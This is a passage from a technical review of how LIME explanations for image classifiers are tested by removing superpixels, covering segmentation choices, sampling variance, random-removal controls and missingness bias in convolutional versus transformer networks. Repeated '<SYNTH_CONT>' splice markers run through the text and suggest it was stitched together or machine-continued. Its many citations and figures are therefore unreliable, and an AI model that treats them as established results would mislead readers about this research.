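|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 72 (0.17) | 39 (0.15) | 33 (0.12) | 43 (0.12) | 44 (0.12) |
| ResNet-101 | 56 (0.22) | 40 (0.17) | 31 (0.14) | 39 (0.15) | 31 (0.13) |
| ViT-384 | 82 (0.20) | 74 (0.15) | 62 (0.12) | 63 (0.14) | 67 (0.11) |

On a fourth network, ConvNext, SAM led SLIC by only 67 to 64. For EfficientNetB4, replacing standard LIME with any of three improved versions changed the count by at most two, while replacing the segmentation changed it by up to 39.

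SAM's explanations covered more of the picture in every row, even with the number of segments matched, so some of its advantage may come from masking a larger area. But area is unlikely to explain all of it. In a smaller test on 50 photographs with EfficientNetB4, masking segments from SAM 2 flipped 34 predictions and masking SLIC superpixels flipped 21, with almost equal coverage (0.16 and 0.15). Masking segments from DETR, an object-detection network, also flipped 34, but covered about twice as much of the picture as SAM 2 did (0.34).

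A more likely explanation is that SAM tends to put the whole object in one segment. When Knab and colleagues divided SAM's most important segments into their parts, such as the body of an airliner, coverage hardly changed (from 0.17 to 0.16), but the number of flips fell from 72 to 45, close to SLIC's 39. Masking an entire airliner easily stops a network from predicting "airliner". The flip confirms that the network was using the plane and not the sky, but it doesn't show which part of the plane mattered.

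SAM's advantage also depends on which score is used. Knab and colleagues removed segments one at a time until the prediction changed, and measured the area under the confidence curve up to that point. A lower area is better. With standard LIME, SAM scored 1.12, worse than watershed at 0.79 and SLIC at 0.81. With the improved versions of LIME, SAM scored best, at 0.44 to 0.50.

Telnoff and colleagues varied the number of segments more directly, keeping the text blocks fixed and dividing the rest of the page into finer and finer grids. Going from a 4 × 4 grid to a 10 × 10 grid improved the deletion AUC from 0.133 to 0.084, but a 30 × 10 grid did no better, at 0.090. The reverse test reveals regions on a blank page, and a higher score is better. Its score fell steadily from 0.522 to 0.266 as the grids became finer. Finer grids could therefore look either harmless or damaging, depending on which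 score is reported.

On ordinary photographs, LIME's AUC also involves a trade-off with superpixel size, as do the AUCs of KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which also score superpixels. A workable size setting for ImageNet and COCO is between about 40 and 80. The final settings in one comparison were 75 for ImageNet and 58 for COCO. It is therefore easy to be unfair to LIME by accident, since a rival method without this setting will look better if LIME is badly tuned.

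### Removing equal areas

*SWAG* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, 2021) removed 1/28 of the picture at a time regardless of the superpixels, which avoided much of the problem that larger superpixels remove more of the picture. LIME's deletion AUC was practically the same with Quickshift as with 50 SLIC superpixels (0.105 and 0.107 on the network VGG16, 0.125 and 0.126 on ResNet50).

Superpixels that follow the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, brought a larger improvement. They lowered LIME's scores to 0.082 and 0.099. Switching between two algorithms that follow colours seems to matter little here, while boundaries that separate sensitive from insensitive areas seem to help. However, LIME then needs access to the network's internals.

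Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, also removed equal shares of pixels, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks. They removed the most important pixels first, then repeated the test with the least important first, and measured the gap between the two average class probabilities, where larger is better. LIME's gap was 15.0 percentage points with a 7 × 7 grid of squares and 17.4 with SLIC set to 49 superpixels. Replacing LIME's calculation with that of SHAP, RISE or a fourth method, while keeping the segmentation, never changed the gap by more than 1.2 points. Blending the weights of neighbouring segments near their borders raised the gap to 16.8 with the grid and 18.2 with SLIC. The grid may have gained more because its borders are more arbitrary.

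In that study, however, the number of masked copies LIME learned from had a larger effect than segmentation. With random masking, LIME's average gap was 6.8 points with 50 copies and 24.1 with 400. Finer segmentation creates more weights to estimate, so a tester who doubles the number of superpixels without adding copies changes both the segmentation and the amount of data available per weight.

The effect of finer superpixels can reverse depending on what the tester holds fixed. They shrink the mask and make flips rarer at a fixed *k*, but allow a more precise choice of what to remove when the area is fixed instead. Hartley and colleagues found that their method, which weights superpixels by gradients instead of by masking, got better deletion scores as the number of superpixels rose, but became worse at locating the object beyond 200 to 300 superpixels.

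### What to report and what to match

Flip rates for removing the "top five superpixels" are comparable between studies only if both report how much of each picture they removed. Studies should report at least the average share of pixels removed. The spread also matters, because one picture may lose 3% and another 30% if a large patch of sky ranks highly.

Studies should also report how many superpixels the algorithm actually produced. In *SUPERVISE*, Walther, Giraud and Clément (2026) show two methods that produced 356 and 427 superpixels when 350 were requested. Only about 40% of the literature on superpixels corrects for such differences. Some algorithms also produce superpixels made up of several disconnected pieces, and Walther and colleagues count each piece separately.

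A reader needs to know the algorithm's settings, the software version and the size of the picture when it was segmented, as well as the algorithm's name. The two versions of Quickshift in the malaria study show why the name alone is not enough. The picture's size matters because a kernel size in pixels has a different effect on a small picture than on a large one. Results can differ even with shared code and default settings. Walther and colleagues found four papers that reported accuracies between 0.946 and 0.959 for SLIC at a nominal 500 superpixels.

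To compare two ways of ranking superpixels, it is best to give both the same superpixels and remove the same area. To compare two segmentations, the tester can plot the flip rate against the share of pixels removed and read both curves at the same share, say 10%. Walther and colleagues similarly interpolate between the superpixel counts that each method produced. The number of masked copies should also be large enough for the finer segmentation.

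Even when the removed area is the same, the damage can differ. One block that covers 10% of a picture can hide a whole animal, while thirty scattered patches with the same total area may leave its outline easy to recognise.

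## What LIME's ranking captures and misses

A LIME weight is a superpixel's average effect over many copies of a picture, most of them about half hidden. The removal test makes only one change, removing the top superpixels from the intact picture. Even with a sensible segmentation, the two can disagree, because a superpixel may matter a lot when much of the picture is hidden but not when the rest is intact, or the other way round.

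### Two superpixels, two models

Two artificial classifiers, OR and AND, each take an image with only two superpixels. OR outputs 1 if at least one superpixel is visible, and AND outputs 1 only if both are. OR represents redundant evidence, such as two dogs when either would be enough for the class "dog". AND represents evidence that only works in combination, such as a shape that spans both superpixels.

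With uniform sampling, the four possible copies are equally common and count equally, so each weight is again the average output with the superpixel visible minus the average with it hidden. Each weight is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for OR and 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 for AND. The intercept makes the surrogate's average output equal the model's, so the intercept is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 for OR and 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4 for AND.

| Visible superpixels | OR | Surrogate for OR | AND | Surrogate for AND |
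|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Both surrogates predict that removing one superpixel will lower the output by 0.5, but OR stays at 1 and AND falls to 0. The test at *k* = 1 therefore flips AND but not OR, although LIME assigned the same weights in both cases. At *k* = 2, both models flip.

A user can't tell from the weights alone which case applies, but the surrogate's value for the intact picture is a hint, because it is too high for OR and too low for AND. The hint can fail when there are many superpixels, since the two kinds of error can cancel.

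### Favouring copies close to the original

LIME's proximity kernel is meant to give more weight to copies near the original. Suppose each hidden superpixel multiplies a copy's weight by *w*, a number between 0 and 1. With two superpixels, the four possible copies have weights of 1, *w*, *w* and *w*². This weighting is equivalent to keeping each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + *w*) and counting all copies equally. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) prove the general case in *GLIME*.

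For OR, the average output is 1 with the first superpixel visible and 1/(1 + *w*) with it hidden, so its weight is the difference, *w*/(1 + *w*). For AND, the averages are 1/(1 + *w*) and 0, so the weight is 1/(1 + *w*). At *w* = 0.5, the weights are 1/3 for OR and 2/3 for AND. As *w* approaches 0, the weights approach 0 and 1, which is how much the output drops when a single superpixel is removed from the intact picture.

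So a narrower kernel makes LIME better at predicting the effect of single removals, but it also pushes both OR weights towards zero. LIME would then rank the two dogs level with a patch of irrelevant sky, even though removing both dogs flips the prediction. The best kernel for *k* = 1 can therefore produce a poor ranking for *k* = 5.

LIME's default kernel is much wider than that. When about half of a picture's 84 superpixels are hidden, hiding one more lowers the copy's weight by only about 4%. This corresponds to *w* ≈ 0.96, which would give OR 0.49 and AND 0.51. The default ranking therefore hardly distinguishes redundant evidence from evidence that works only in combination.

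### The best set need not be the top of the list

Suppose a two-class classifier starts from a "dog" probability of 0.10, adds 0.60 if at least one of two dog faces, A and B, is visible, and adds 0.25 if a leash, C, is visible. The intact picture gets a probability of 0.95. With uniform sampling, LIME gives each face a weight of 0.30 and the leash a weight of 0.25.

| Removed | Probability of "dog" |
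|---|---|
| A or B alone | 0.95 |
| C | 0.70 |
| A and C | 0.70 |
| A and B | 0.35 |

LIME ranks the faces first, and they matter most to this classifier, but removing only the top superpixel has no effect. The best single superpixel to remove is the leash, and the best pair is the two faces. A ranking that starts with the leash can't have the two faces as its top two, so no ranking is best at both *k* = 1 and *k* = 2. When the evidence is redundant, a correct ranking can fail this test at a small *k*, and a tester who stops at *k* = 1 would wrongly conclude that LIME's ranking is bad.

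This makes the result from Vermeire and Martens harder to interpret. In some trials, masking LIME's choices may have failed to flip the prediction because of redundancy, not because LIME picked irrelevant superpixels. Their own step-by-step search can also remove more superpixels than necessary. Here it would remove the leash first, then one face, which wouldn't help, and then the other face, even though removing two superpixels would be enough.

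### The limit of LIME's weights

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's weights settle around a fixed limit as the number of copies grows. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, and without the penalty term, the weights come within $\epsilon$ of that limit with probability at least $1-\eta$ once the number of copies $n$ exceeds a constant times

$$\epsilon^{-2}\,d^{7}\,e^{4/\nu^2}\log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

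where $d$ is the number of superpixels and $\nu$ is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. The theorem therefore establishes that a limit exists, but it's no help in choosing between 1,000 copies and 5,000. Garreau and Mardaoui themselves call the guarantee quite poor when there are many superpixels or the kernel is narrow.

They also show that the limit is linear in the classifier, so if a model is the sum of two others, its weights are the sums of theirs. For example, adding the outputs of OR and AND gives the number of visible superpixels. Each superpixel should then get a weight of 1, which is the sum of its weights of 1/2 under OR and 1/2 under AND.

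Linearity leads to a general rule. Any classifier's output on masked copies can be written as a constant plus a sum of terms $a_S$, each of which applies only when every superpixel in a set $S$ is visible. As an earlier example showed, LIME gives a weight of $1/2^{p-1}$ to each of *p* superpixels that are only useful together. With all copies counting equally, it follows that

$$\beta_j=\sum_{S\ni j}\frac{a_S}{2^{|S|-1}},\qquad\text{loss from removing }R=\sum_{S\cap R\neq\emptyset}a_S$$

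where $|S|$ is the number of superpixels in $S$, and $R$ is the set that the test removes. OR has a term of 1 for each superpixel and a term of −1 for the pair. LIME counts half of that −1 towards each superpixel, giving 1/2, while the loss from removing one superpixel includes all of it, giving 0. LIME's weights are sure to predict every removal correctly only if the superpixels act independently, so that all the terms for larger sets are zero.

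The Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, divides each term equally among its superpixels. For a pair, this gives the same result as LIME, but for a shape split into ten pieces, each piece gets 0.1, compared with LIME's 0.002. Rashid and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling. The Shapley value gives equal total weight to each possible number of hidden superpixels, whereas nearly all of LIME's copies have about half their superpixels hidden. This may be one reason SHAP's choices flipped the prediction more often than LIME's in the Vermeire and Martens study.

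Garreau and Mardaoui also linked LIME to integrated gradients. That method fades the picture into its masked version, averages the network's gradient at each pixel along the way, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. If the network is smooth, the sum of these values within each superpixel approximates its LIME weight. On small CIFAR-10 pictures, the two methods' top five superpixels overlapped almost perfectly (0.99) for a network with one hidden layer. For convolutional networks, the overlap fell from 0.81 to 0.71 as depth increased, and it was lower still for the large ImageNet networks.

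The approximation needs about 20 gradient calculations instead of 1,000 runs of the classifier. It fails for a random forest, whose gradient is zero everywhere. It also has the same problem with OR and AND, since integrated gradients average over faded pictures much as LIME averages over half-hidden ones.

### Different runs, different rankings

A real LIME run only estimates the limiting weights. If the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 and LIME uses 1,000 equally weighted copies, each weight has a standard error of about 0.019. Suppose the fifth and sixth superpixels have true weights of 0.06 and 0.05. LIME would then put them in the wrong order in more than a third of runs, so the top-five test would mask different superpixels from run to run. Halving the standard error takes four times as many copies.

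Studies disagree about how much the rankings vary in practice. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with ten random seeds on 100 ImageNet pictures. Even with more than 2,000 copies, two runs shared only around 11 of their top 20 superpixels, an overlap score of about 0.4. Lindl and colleagues ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet pictures with mostly default settings and found much better agreement. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.889 for the top ten superpixels.

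The kernel may explain much of the gap. Tan and colleagues analyse a version in which, at a width of 0.25, each hidden superpixel multiplies a copy's weight by about one ten-millionth. Nearly every copy then has almost no effect on the fit, so the penalty term shrinks all the superpixels' coefficients towards zero and their order depends on noise. LIME's default cosine distance gives a half-hidden copy a weight of 0.50, so this explanation shouldn't apply to the default version.

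Their remedy is to draw copies directly from the reweighted distribution, and they report stable rankings with 200 to 400 copies. At a width of 0.25, however, their formula would hide an expected total of only about 0.003 superpixels across 400 copies of a picture with 60 superpixels. Rankings from such copies could agree perfectly and still contain no information about the classifier.

The measure of agreement between runs should match the test. *S-LIME* (2021) points out that the overlap score ignores order, so two runs that differ only in the order of their top two features still score 1. Order doesn't matter for a test that masks the top *k* superpixels all at once, but it does for a deletion curve, where it determines what is removed at each step.

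Stable rankings can also do badly in removal tests. For the scanned documents that Telnoff and colleagues studied, they measured the average rank correlation between runs:

$$\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\rho_s\bigl(\beta^{(a)},\beta^{(b)}\bigr)$$

Here $R$ is the number of runs, $\beta^{(a)}$ is the list of weights from run $a$, and $\rho_s$ is Spearman's rank correlation. A plain 4 × 4 grid was the most stable segmentation, at 0.975, and Quickshift was the least stable, at 0.432, but Quickshift had the better deletion AUC, 0.073 against 0.126. Sixteen large squares are easy to rank consistently but too coarse to isolate a small piece of evidence. The correlation covers every region, so Quickshift's low score may partly reflect changes in the order of superpixels with weights near zero, which hardly affect the top of the list.

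### Attempts to stabilise the ranking

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, steady the weights by combining them with prior knowledge. In the simplest case, with one feature, the result is a weighted average:

$$\beta=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha cn}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha cn}{\lambda+\alpha cn}\,\hat\beta$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the prior guess, $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from $n$ new copies, $c$ is each copy's proximity weight, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are the precisions of the guess and of the new data. The guess can come from Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that uses the network's gradients. Because the guess is the same in every run, it reduces the effect of sampling noise.

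BayLIME had a better average deletion AUC than LIME and SHAP over 1,000 pictures for each number of copies. The advantage shrank as the number of copies grew, and Zhao and colleagues see the main benefit at about 100 to 400 copies. They acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

SLICE, Bora and colleagues' method, changes LIME in two ways. It resamples the set of masked copies 10,000 times, fits a surrogate model to each resample, and stops masking any superpixel whose weight changes sign. It also blurs superpixels instead of blacking them out, using the blur strength that gives the surrogate the best fit after adjusting for the number of superpixels. They compared SLICE with LIME and BayLIME on 50 pictures from each of two datasets, using two networks and 20 runs. In their cat example, LIME placed some superpixels among the five most supportive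 in one run and among the five most opposed in another.

SLICE was far more consistent than LIME and BayLIME. Bora and colleagues scored consistency on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines stability of sign and rank, and they report a median gain of 0.60 to 0.76 over LIME and 0.48 to 0.67 over BayLIME. Most of the gain seems to come from the blur. Blur alone scored within 0.01 to 0.22 of the full method, while dropping unstable superpixels without blur scored more than 0.5 below it.

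The gains on deletion were much smaller. SLICE's deletion AUC was better than LIME's for 44 to 49 of the 50 pictures in each combination of dataset and network, but the median improvement was only 0.005 to 0.010. The median improvement over BayLIME was 0.006 to 0.008, so BayLIME's extra consistency seems to have brought little or no benefit in this test. The differences are statistically significant (*p* < 10⁻⁷) but too small to mean much for someone reading an individual explanation.

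SLICE also scored better on AOPC, but that comparison removed superpixels with SLICE's own blur, which probably favours SLICE because it learned its weights from blurred copies. Bora and colleagues estimate that LIME had a 32% to 41% chance of a negative AOPC for deletion, meaning that removal raised confidence on average. They also say that few pictures actually had negative scores. The estimate comes from a smoothed curve, which extends below zero when many scores are just above it. SLICE took about four times as long as LIME, at 89 seconds per picture against 19 on Inception V3.

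*MindfulLIME* (Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar, 2025) removes LIME's random sampling. Its algorithm masks each superpixel alone, then masks growing groups of neighbours in a fixed order. It keeps only the masked copies for which the classifier's probability stays above a threshold. In ten runs on each of 200 chest X-rays, it was 100% stable, while LIME still varied with 4,000 copies. But any deterministic method is perfectly repeatable, and so is ordinary LIME with a fixed random seed, even though fixing the seed doesn't reduce the sampling error.

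The filter is also a concern for removal tests. If masking one superpixel lowers the probability below the threshold, MindfulLIME discards that copy and never masks the superpixel again. The surrogate then has no data for estimating that superpixel's weight, even though it may be the most important one in the picture. With model AND, the algorithm would discard both superpixels. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar found that MindfulLIME's explanations matched regions marked by doctors better than LIME's did. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but checking whether they are faithful would require a deletion test.

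Stratified sampling, proposed by Rashid and colleagues, addresses the shortage of nearly intact copies. In one hyena picture divided into 200 superpixels, hiding about half of them flattened the classifier's output, and LIME's weights were tiny and almost uniform. Stratified sampling picks a random probability between 0 and 1 for each copy and keeps each superpixel with that probability, so every number of visible superpixels is equally likely. On 150 ImageNet pictures, this method produced more varied weights and, on average, a better surrogate fit.

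However, Rashid and colleagues multiply each copy's weight by a correction factor that undoes the oversampling. With 84 superpixels, more than three quarters of the copies would have fewer than 33 or more than 51 visible, but the correction returns their combined influence to roughly the original 5%. With enough copies, the superpixel weights approach the same limit as ordinary LIME's, so OR and AND remain almost indistinguishable. More varied superpixel weights don't prove that the ranking is better, because noise also spreads weights out. The study did not include a removal test.

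### How many runs to average

LIME's ranking varies randomly from run to run, so the test score does too. Most studies of LIME's stability on images use 10 or 20 runs per image, and 10 is a reasonable default for a removal test.

Suppose a test on 100 pictures has a flip rate of 50%. A single result, flip or no flip, then has a variance of 0.25. Say that 0.15 of this comes from differences between pictures and 0.10 from randomness between runs. The standard error of the flip rate is

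$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{N}+\frac{0.10}{NR}}$$

for $N$ pictures and $R$ runs per picture. With 100 pictures, it is 5.0 percentage points for one run, 4.0 for ten and 3.9 for a hundred. Testing 200 pictures once each would give 3.5 points at a fifth of the cost of ten runs on 100. After a few runs, then, extra pictures improve the average more than extra runs do, although repeated runs are still necessary to measure how much LIME itself varies.

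Conclusions about a single picture need more than ten runs. Even if the prediction flips in all ten, the true chance of a flip could be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level. With 20 flips in 20 runs, that lower bound rises to 86%.

Testers can average either the scores or the weights across runs. Averaging the scores shows how well LIME does for someone who runs it once. Averaging the weights and then masking once tests a less noisy explanation, roughly what LIME would produce with ten times as many copies. If averaging the weights gives a much higher score, LIME needs more copies. If both scores are low, more sampling probably won't help, and redundancy is one possible cause.

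Ten runs on each of 100 pictures still give a sample size of 100, because runs on the same picture are not independent. The tester should average the runs for each picture first, then calculate the confidence interval or paired comparison across pictures. The tester should report the variation between runs separately, for example as the standard deviation of the ten overall flip rates. Counts of the pictures that flipped in every run, in some runs and in none are also useful, because a flip rate of 50% could mean that half the pictures always flip or that every picture flips half the time.

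## Comparing LIME's superpixels with random ones

Suppose that masking LIME's top five superpixels flips the prediction in 70 of 100 pictures, and masking five random superpixels flips it in 62 of the same pictures. Without the second result, the first would overstate the evidence for LIME's ranking. A mask can change a prediction by hiding what the classifier was using, but classifiers also rarely see photographs with black patches during training and may react badly to them wherever they are. A flip rate alone doesn't separate these causes, so the test needs a control that masks superpixels LIME didn't choose.

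### Four explanations on two networks

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, ran this comparison on 10,000 pictures, every fifth one in the ImageNet validation set. They used two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels, so they had to fill removed regions with something and chose black. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the square's content and position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so they could drop the tokens of a removed region.

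For the main experiment, they used the 196 squares of a 14 × 14 grid as features instead of superpixels. They ran LIME with 1,000 masked copies per picture and fitted the surrogate to the logit of the predicted class. They then removed the top *k* squares according to each of four explanations: the network's own, one from the same architecture trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one.

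On the ResNet, all four explanations flipped predictions at roughly the same rate, so random squares did about as well as the ones LIME had picked for that network. On the ViT, the network's own explanation flipped predictions fastest, followed by the one from the other seed, while the ResNet's explanation and the random one flipped few.

Two things may explain the tie on the ResNet, and both seem to apply. First, black squares may do so much damage during the test that it hardly matters what they cover. In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues removed squares in order of salience, a rough measure of relevance taken from the network's gradients. The ResNet's predictions flipped rapidly even when the least salient squares were removed first. Second, LIME's ranking for the ResNet may itself have been close to random, because LIME derived it from pictures full of black squares.

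A test with different mask colours supports the second reason. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight colours, made by turning red, green and blue fully on or off, and measured how much the top features agreed for each of the 28 pairs of colours. The ResNet's explanations disagreed almost as much as random ones. The ViT's agreed perfectly, but only because dropping a token involves no colour. Recently, Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple fills on a picture of a band-aid, and LIME never ranked the band-aid first.

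Jain and colleagues also repeated the removal test with SLIC superpixels, on pictures that had more than 130 of them. The explanations were again harder to tell apart on the ResNet than on the ViT, and masking random superpixels still flipped the ResNet's predictions quickly. Masking random superpixels hurt the ViT more than masking random squares had, probably because the superpixels were larger on average. The ViT also lost every token that a removed superpixel touched, so it lost more of the picture than the mask covered, which may have added to the effect. These superpixels were much finer than LIME's default ones.

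Finally, they retrained both networks on pictures with half the squares removed at random. The four explanations now gave different results on the ResNet, and the ResNet's own explanation did best. The results for the ViT hardly changed. So a convolutional network can give informative results in this test if its training has prepared it for black squares. However, the retrained ResNet is a different classifier, so a good result on it doesn't validate explanations of the original. The same objection applies to remove-and-retrain tests.

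### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues call the underlying problem missingness bias, meaning that the mask itself changes the model's output, apart from any effect of losing the masked content. The wrong predictions often describe the mask rather than the picture's subject. When the researchers covered a random half of each picture with a grid of black squares, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It labelled a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black.

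By the time a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new predictions were largely unrelated to the original class, as measured by distance in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. When the ViT changed its prediction, the new class was usually related to the original.

The bias also appeared in other convolutional networks and with other fills, including the dataset's average colour and random colours. It was weaker with very large squares and with blur. But blur leaves some of the content, and Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise completely blurred pictures.

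Jain and colleagues trained networks to list the objects in a scene, then masked the people in 21,634 photographs, except where they overlapped the box around another object. This should have had little effect on the list of remaining objects, though some change would be reasonable, since a person holding something is a clue to what it is. The ResNet's list changed more than the ViT's. The same people were masked for both networks, which suggests that the mask itself caused the ResNet's larger change.

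Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the usual formula for the size of the bias. Let $P(c)$ be the share of intact pictures that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and $P'(c)$ the share after random masking. Then

$$\text{missingness bias}=\sum_c P'(c)\,\log\frac{P'(c)}{P(c)}$$

This bias is zero if the shares stay the same. If a classifier labels half of a set of brain scans "tumour" when they are intact but only a tenth when they are masked, the bias is 0.1 log 0.2 + 0.9 log 1.8, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

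The formula is a good warning sign but a poor measure of what went wrong in any one picture. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, and a mask that covers the tumour should change the answer to "healthy", which the formula would count as bias. Sridhar and colleagues partly dealt with the second problem by not masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be, but the shift towards "healthy" persisted. In one scan, their classifier changed its answer to "healthy" although the tumour was still plainly visible.

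That classifier was a vision transformer with blacked-out patches, so transformers can also show missingness bias, and much of the benefit in the Jain study may come from dropping tokens. Jain and colleagues also tested a ViT with black squares, which showed much less bias than the ResNet but more than a ViT with dropped tokens. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) overstates the benefit of token dropping when it describes the method as causing no missingness bias.

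Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little compute. They leave the classifier unchanged and fit a linear layer to its logits, so that the corrected output on a masked image matches the original prediction on the intact one. This reduced the bias substantially, often by more than retraining did. The correction has a drawback for a removal test, because the layer is fitted to preserve the original prediction under random masks even when a mask hides the evidence. A linear layer can't restore that evidence, but it can favour certain classes. It would be sensible to report flips with and without the correction, along with the random control for each.

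### Training matters as much as architecture

Whether removal tests work on a network may depend on its training as well as its architecture. Jain and colleagues found that the tests worked on a transformer and failed on a convolutional network, but they trained both with only basic augmentation (random crops and horizontal flips). In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained using a modern procedure with much heavier augmentation. The second network still predicted the correct class with confidence when large parts of the picture were a constant colour, apparently because it had learned to ignore blank patches. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) likewise found that training with removed patches made both a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S more robust to hidden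 regions.

A tester therefore has to run the random control on the classifier in question, rather than assume that a ResNet will fail or a transformer will pass.

Blücher and colleagues quantify that control by computing the deletion AUC for a random order of removal. If this AUC is low, the classifier loses its prediction quickly no matter what is removed, so a good ranking can do little better. Likewise, with a random flip rate of 62%, even a perfect ranking could raise the rate by at most 38 percentage points.

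They then tested several gradient-based explanation methods on 100 ImageNet pictures in 40 set-ups, varying the fill, the number of superpixels and the network. In the set-ups where random removal did the most damage, the random order consistently beat established explanation methods. The fill affected the damage most, followed by the number of superpixels, the network and the shape of the superpixels.

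### Random controls in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the four-way comparison with LIME on newer models. The closest recent study is *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* by Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), which did not include LIME. They tested several explanation methods on ResNet-50, VGG, AlexNet and the transformer ViT-B/16, removing the 10% to 50% of pixels selected by each method and comparing the results with random removal. On all four networks, deleting pixels often failed to distinguish real explanations from random ones.

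They also measured the average distance between the real explanations and the random one, after rescaling the scores so that the worst method scored 0 and the best 1. With deletion, the distance was 0.26 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the transformer. Filling with average colours instead gave 0.22 and 0.54, so the transformer's result depended heavily on the fill. These distances are absolute values, so a set-up in which real explanations did worse than random could also score well. Cohen and colleagues prefer inpainting, which fills the gap with generated content.

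Their random control may also have damaged the pictures too much. Many explanation methods highlight compact areas, but the control removed single pixels scattered across the whole picture, which damages every part of it. Cohen and colleagues suspect that this effect explains why SmoothGrad, a method with scattered heatmaps, got good deletion scores on convolutional networks.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* included a random control in its study of wafer maps. For a ResNet, removing pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM led to a deletion AUC of 0.486, against 0.498 for a random order. For a small vision transformer explained through its attention weights, the figures were about 0.2 and 0.48. The near-tie for the ResNet resembles the Jain result, but the most likely cause is Grad-CAM, because the test could separate a good ranking from a random one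 on the same network. RISE, which scores pixels by masking at random much as LIME does, reached about 0.1 on all the networks, including the ResNet. Black is also the background colour of a wafer map, so black pixels may be less disruptive there than in a photograph. When the study used blur instead of black, the order of the networks reversed.

Outside pure image classification, *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found that masking top-ranked features always hurt performance more than masking the same number of random ones. The masking set the features' internal representations to zero instead of painting over pixels. In these studies, real explanations often perform about the same as random ones, but far from always. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists comparison with random explanations as an established check, so leaving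 it out is hard to excuse.

### Which superpixels to compare with

The basic control masks the same number of random superpixels as the LIME test, in the same picture and with the same fill. LIME's top superpixels tend to be larger than average, so the control should also match their total area. The tester can draw many random sets of five and keep only those whose total area is within, say, 10% of the LIME set's area. If the LIME set includes a huge patch of sky, there may be no such set. The tester can then match the area with more superpixels and report those pictures separately.

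The shape of the masked area can also affect the comparison. LIME's top superpixels are often next to each other, so masking them leaves one large hole, while masking random ones leaves five small holes. Blücher and colleagues found that simple fills did more damage with many small superpixels than with a few large ones covering the same area. The random control could therefore flip too many predictions and make LIME look worse than it is. Random sets with about as many separate holes as the LIME set would help check this. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tried something related with pixels, masking a random 9,000 of the 12,000 that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This keeps the mask in roughly the same place but breaks up its shape.

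LIME's lowest-ranked superpixels can serve as a second control. If masking them flips nearly as many predictions as masking the top ones, either the mask itself is causing the flips or the ranking is poor. Superpixels with weights near zero are better controls than the most negative ones, whose removal should raise the probability of the predicted class. But low-ranked superpixels are often plain areas such as sky, and filling a plain area with its average colour changes almost nothing, so this control can miss a bias that appears only when the mask covers detailed areas.

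Blücher and colleagues use both ends of the ranking. If $M$ is the area under the probability curve when the most important superpixels go first, $L$ the area when the least important go first, and $R$ the area for a random order, the total gain over random is

$$(R-M)+(L-R)=L-M$$

With areas of 0.35, 0.70 and 0.50 for $M$, $L$ and $R$, the gains are $R - M = 0.15$ and $L - R = 0.20$, and their total is $L - M = 0.35$. The random term $R$ cancels, which makes the score less dependent on the fill. Their 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings of explanation methods when the most important superpixels were removed first and 23 when the least important were removed first, but only 7 when the methods were ranked by the difference $L - M$. Pihlgren and Främling measured the same difference in their study of segmentation. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural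 Networks* (2022) also compares the two orders, to separate the fall in accuracy caused by lost information from the fall caused by the mask itself.

An explanation of another model is a stricter control than random superpixels. Photographers usually put the subject in the middle, so a ranking that favoured the centre would probably beat random superpixels even if it didn't depend on the classifier. An explanation of a different network would share that advantage. If removing the top superpixels from the classifier's own explanation still flips more predictions, as it did for the ViT, the ranking has captured something specific to that classifier. A tie is harder to interpret, because the two networks may rely on the same parts of the image, especially if they differ only in their random seed. Both explanations should use the same superpixels and explain the same class.

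*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends also comparing against the best removal order that a search can find. The search by Vermeire and Martens could supply this order for flips. Random superpixels would then mark the bottom of the scale, and the search result would mark the top.

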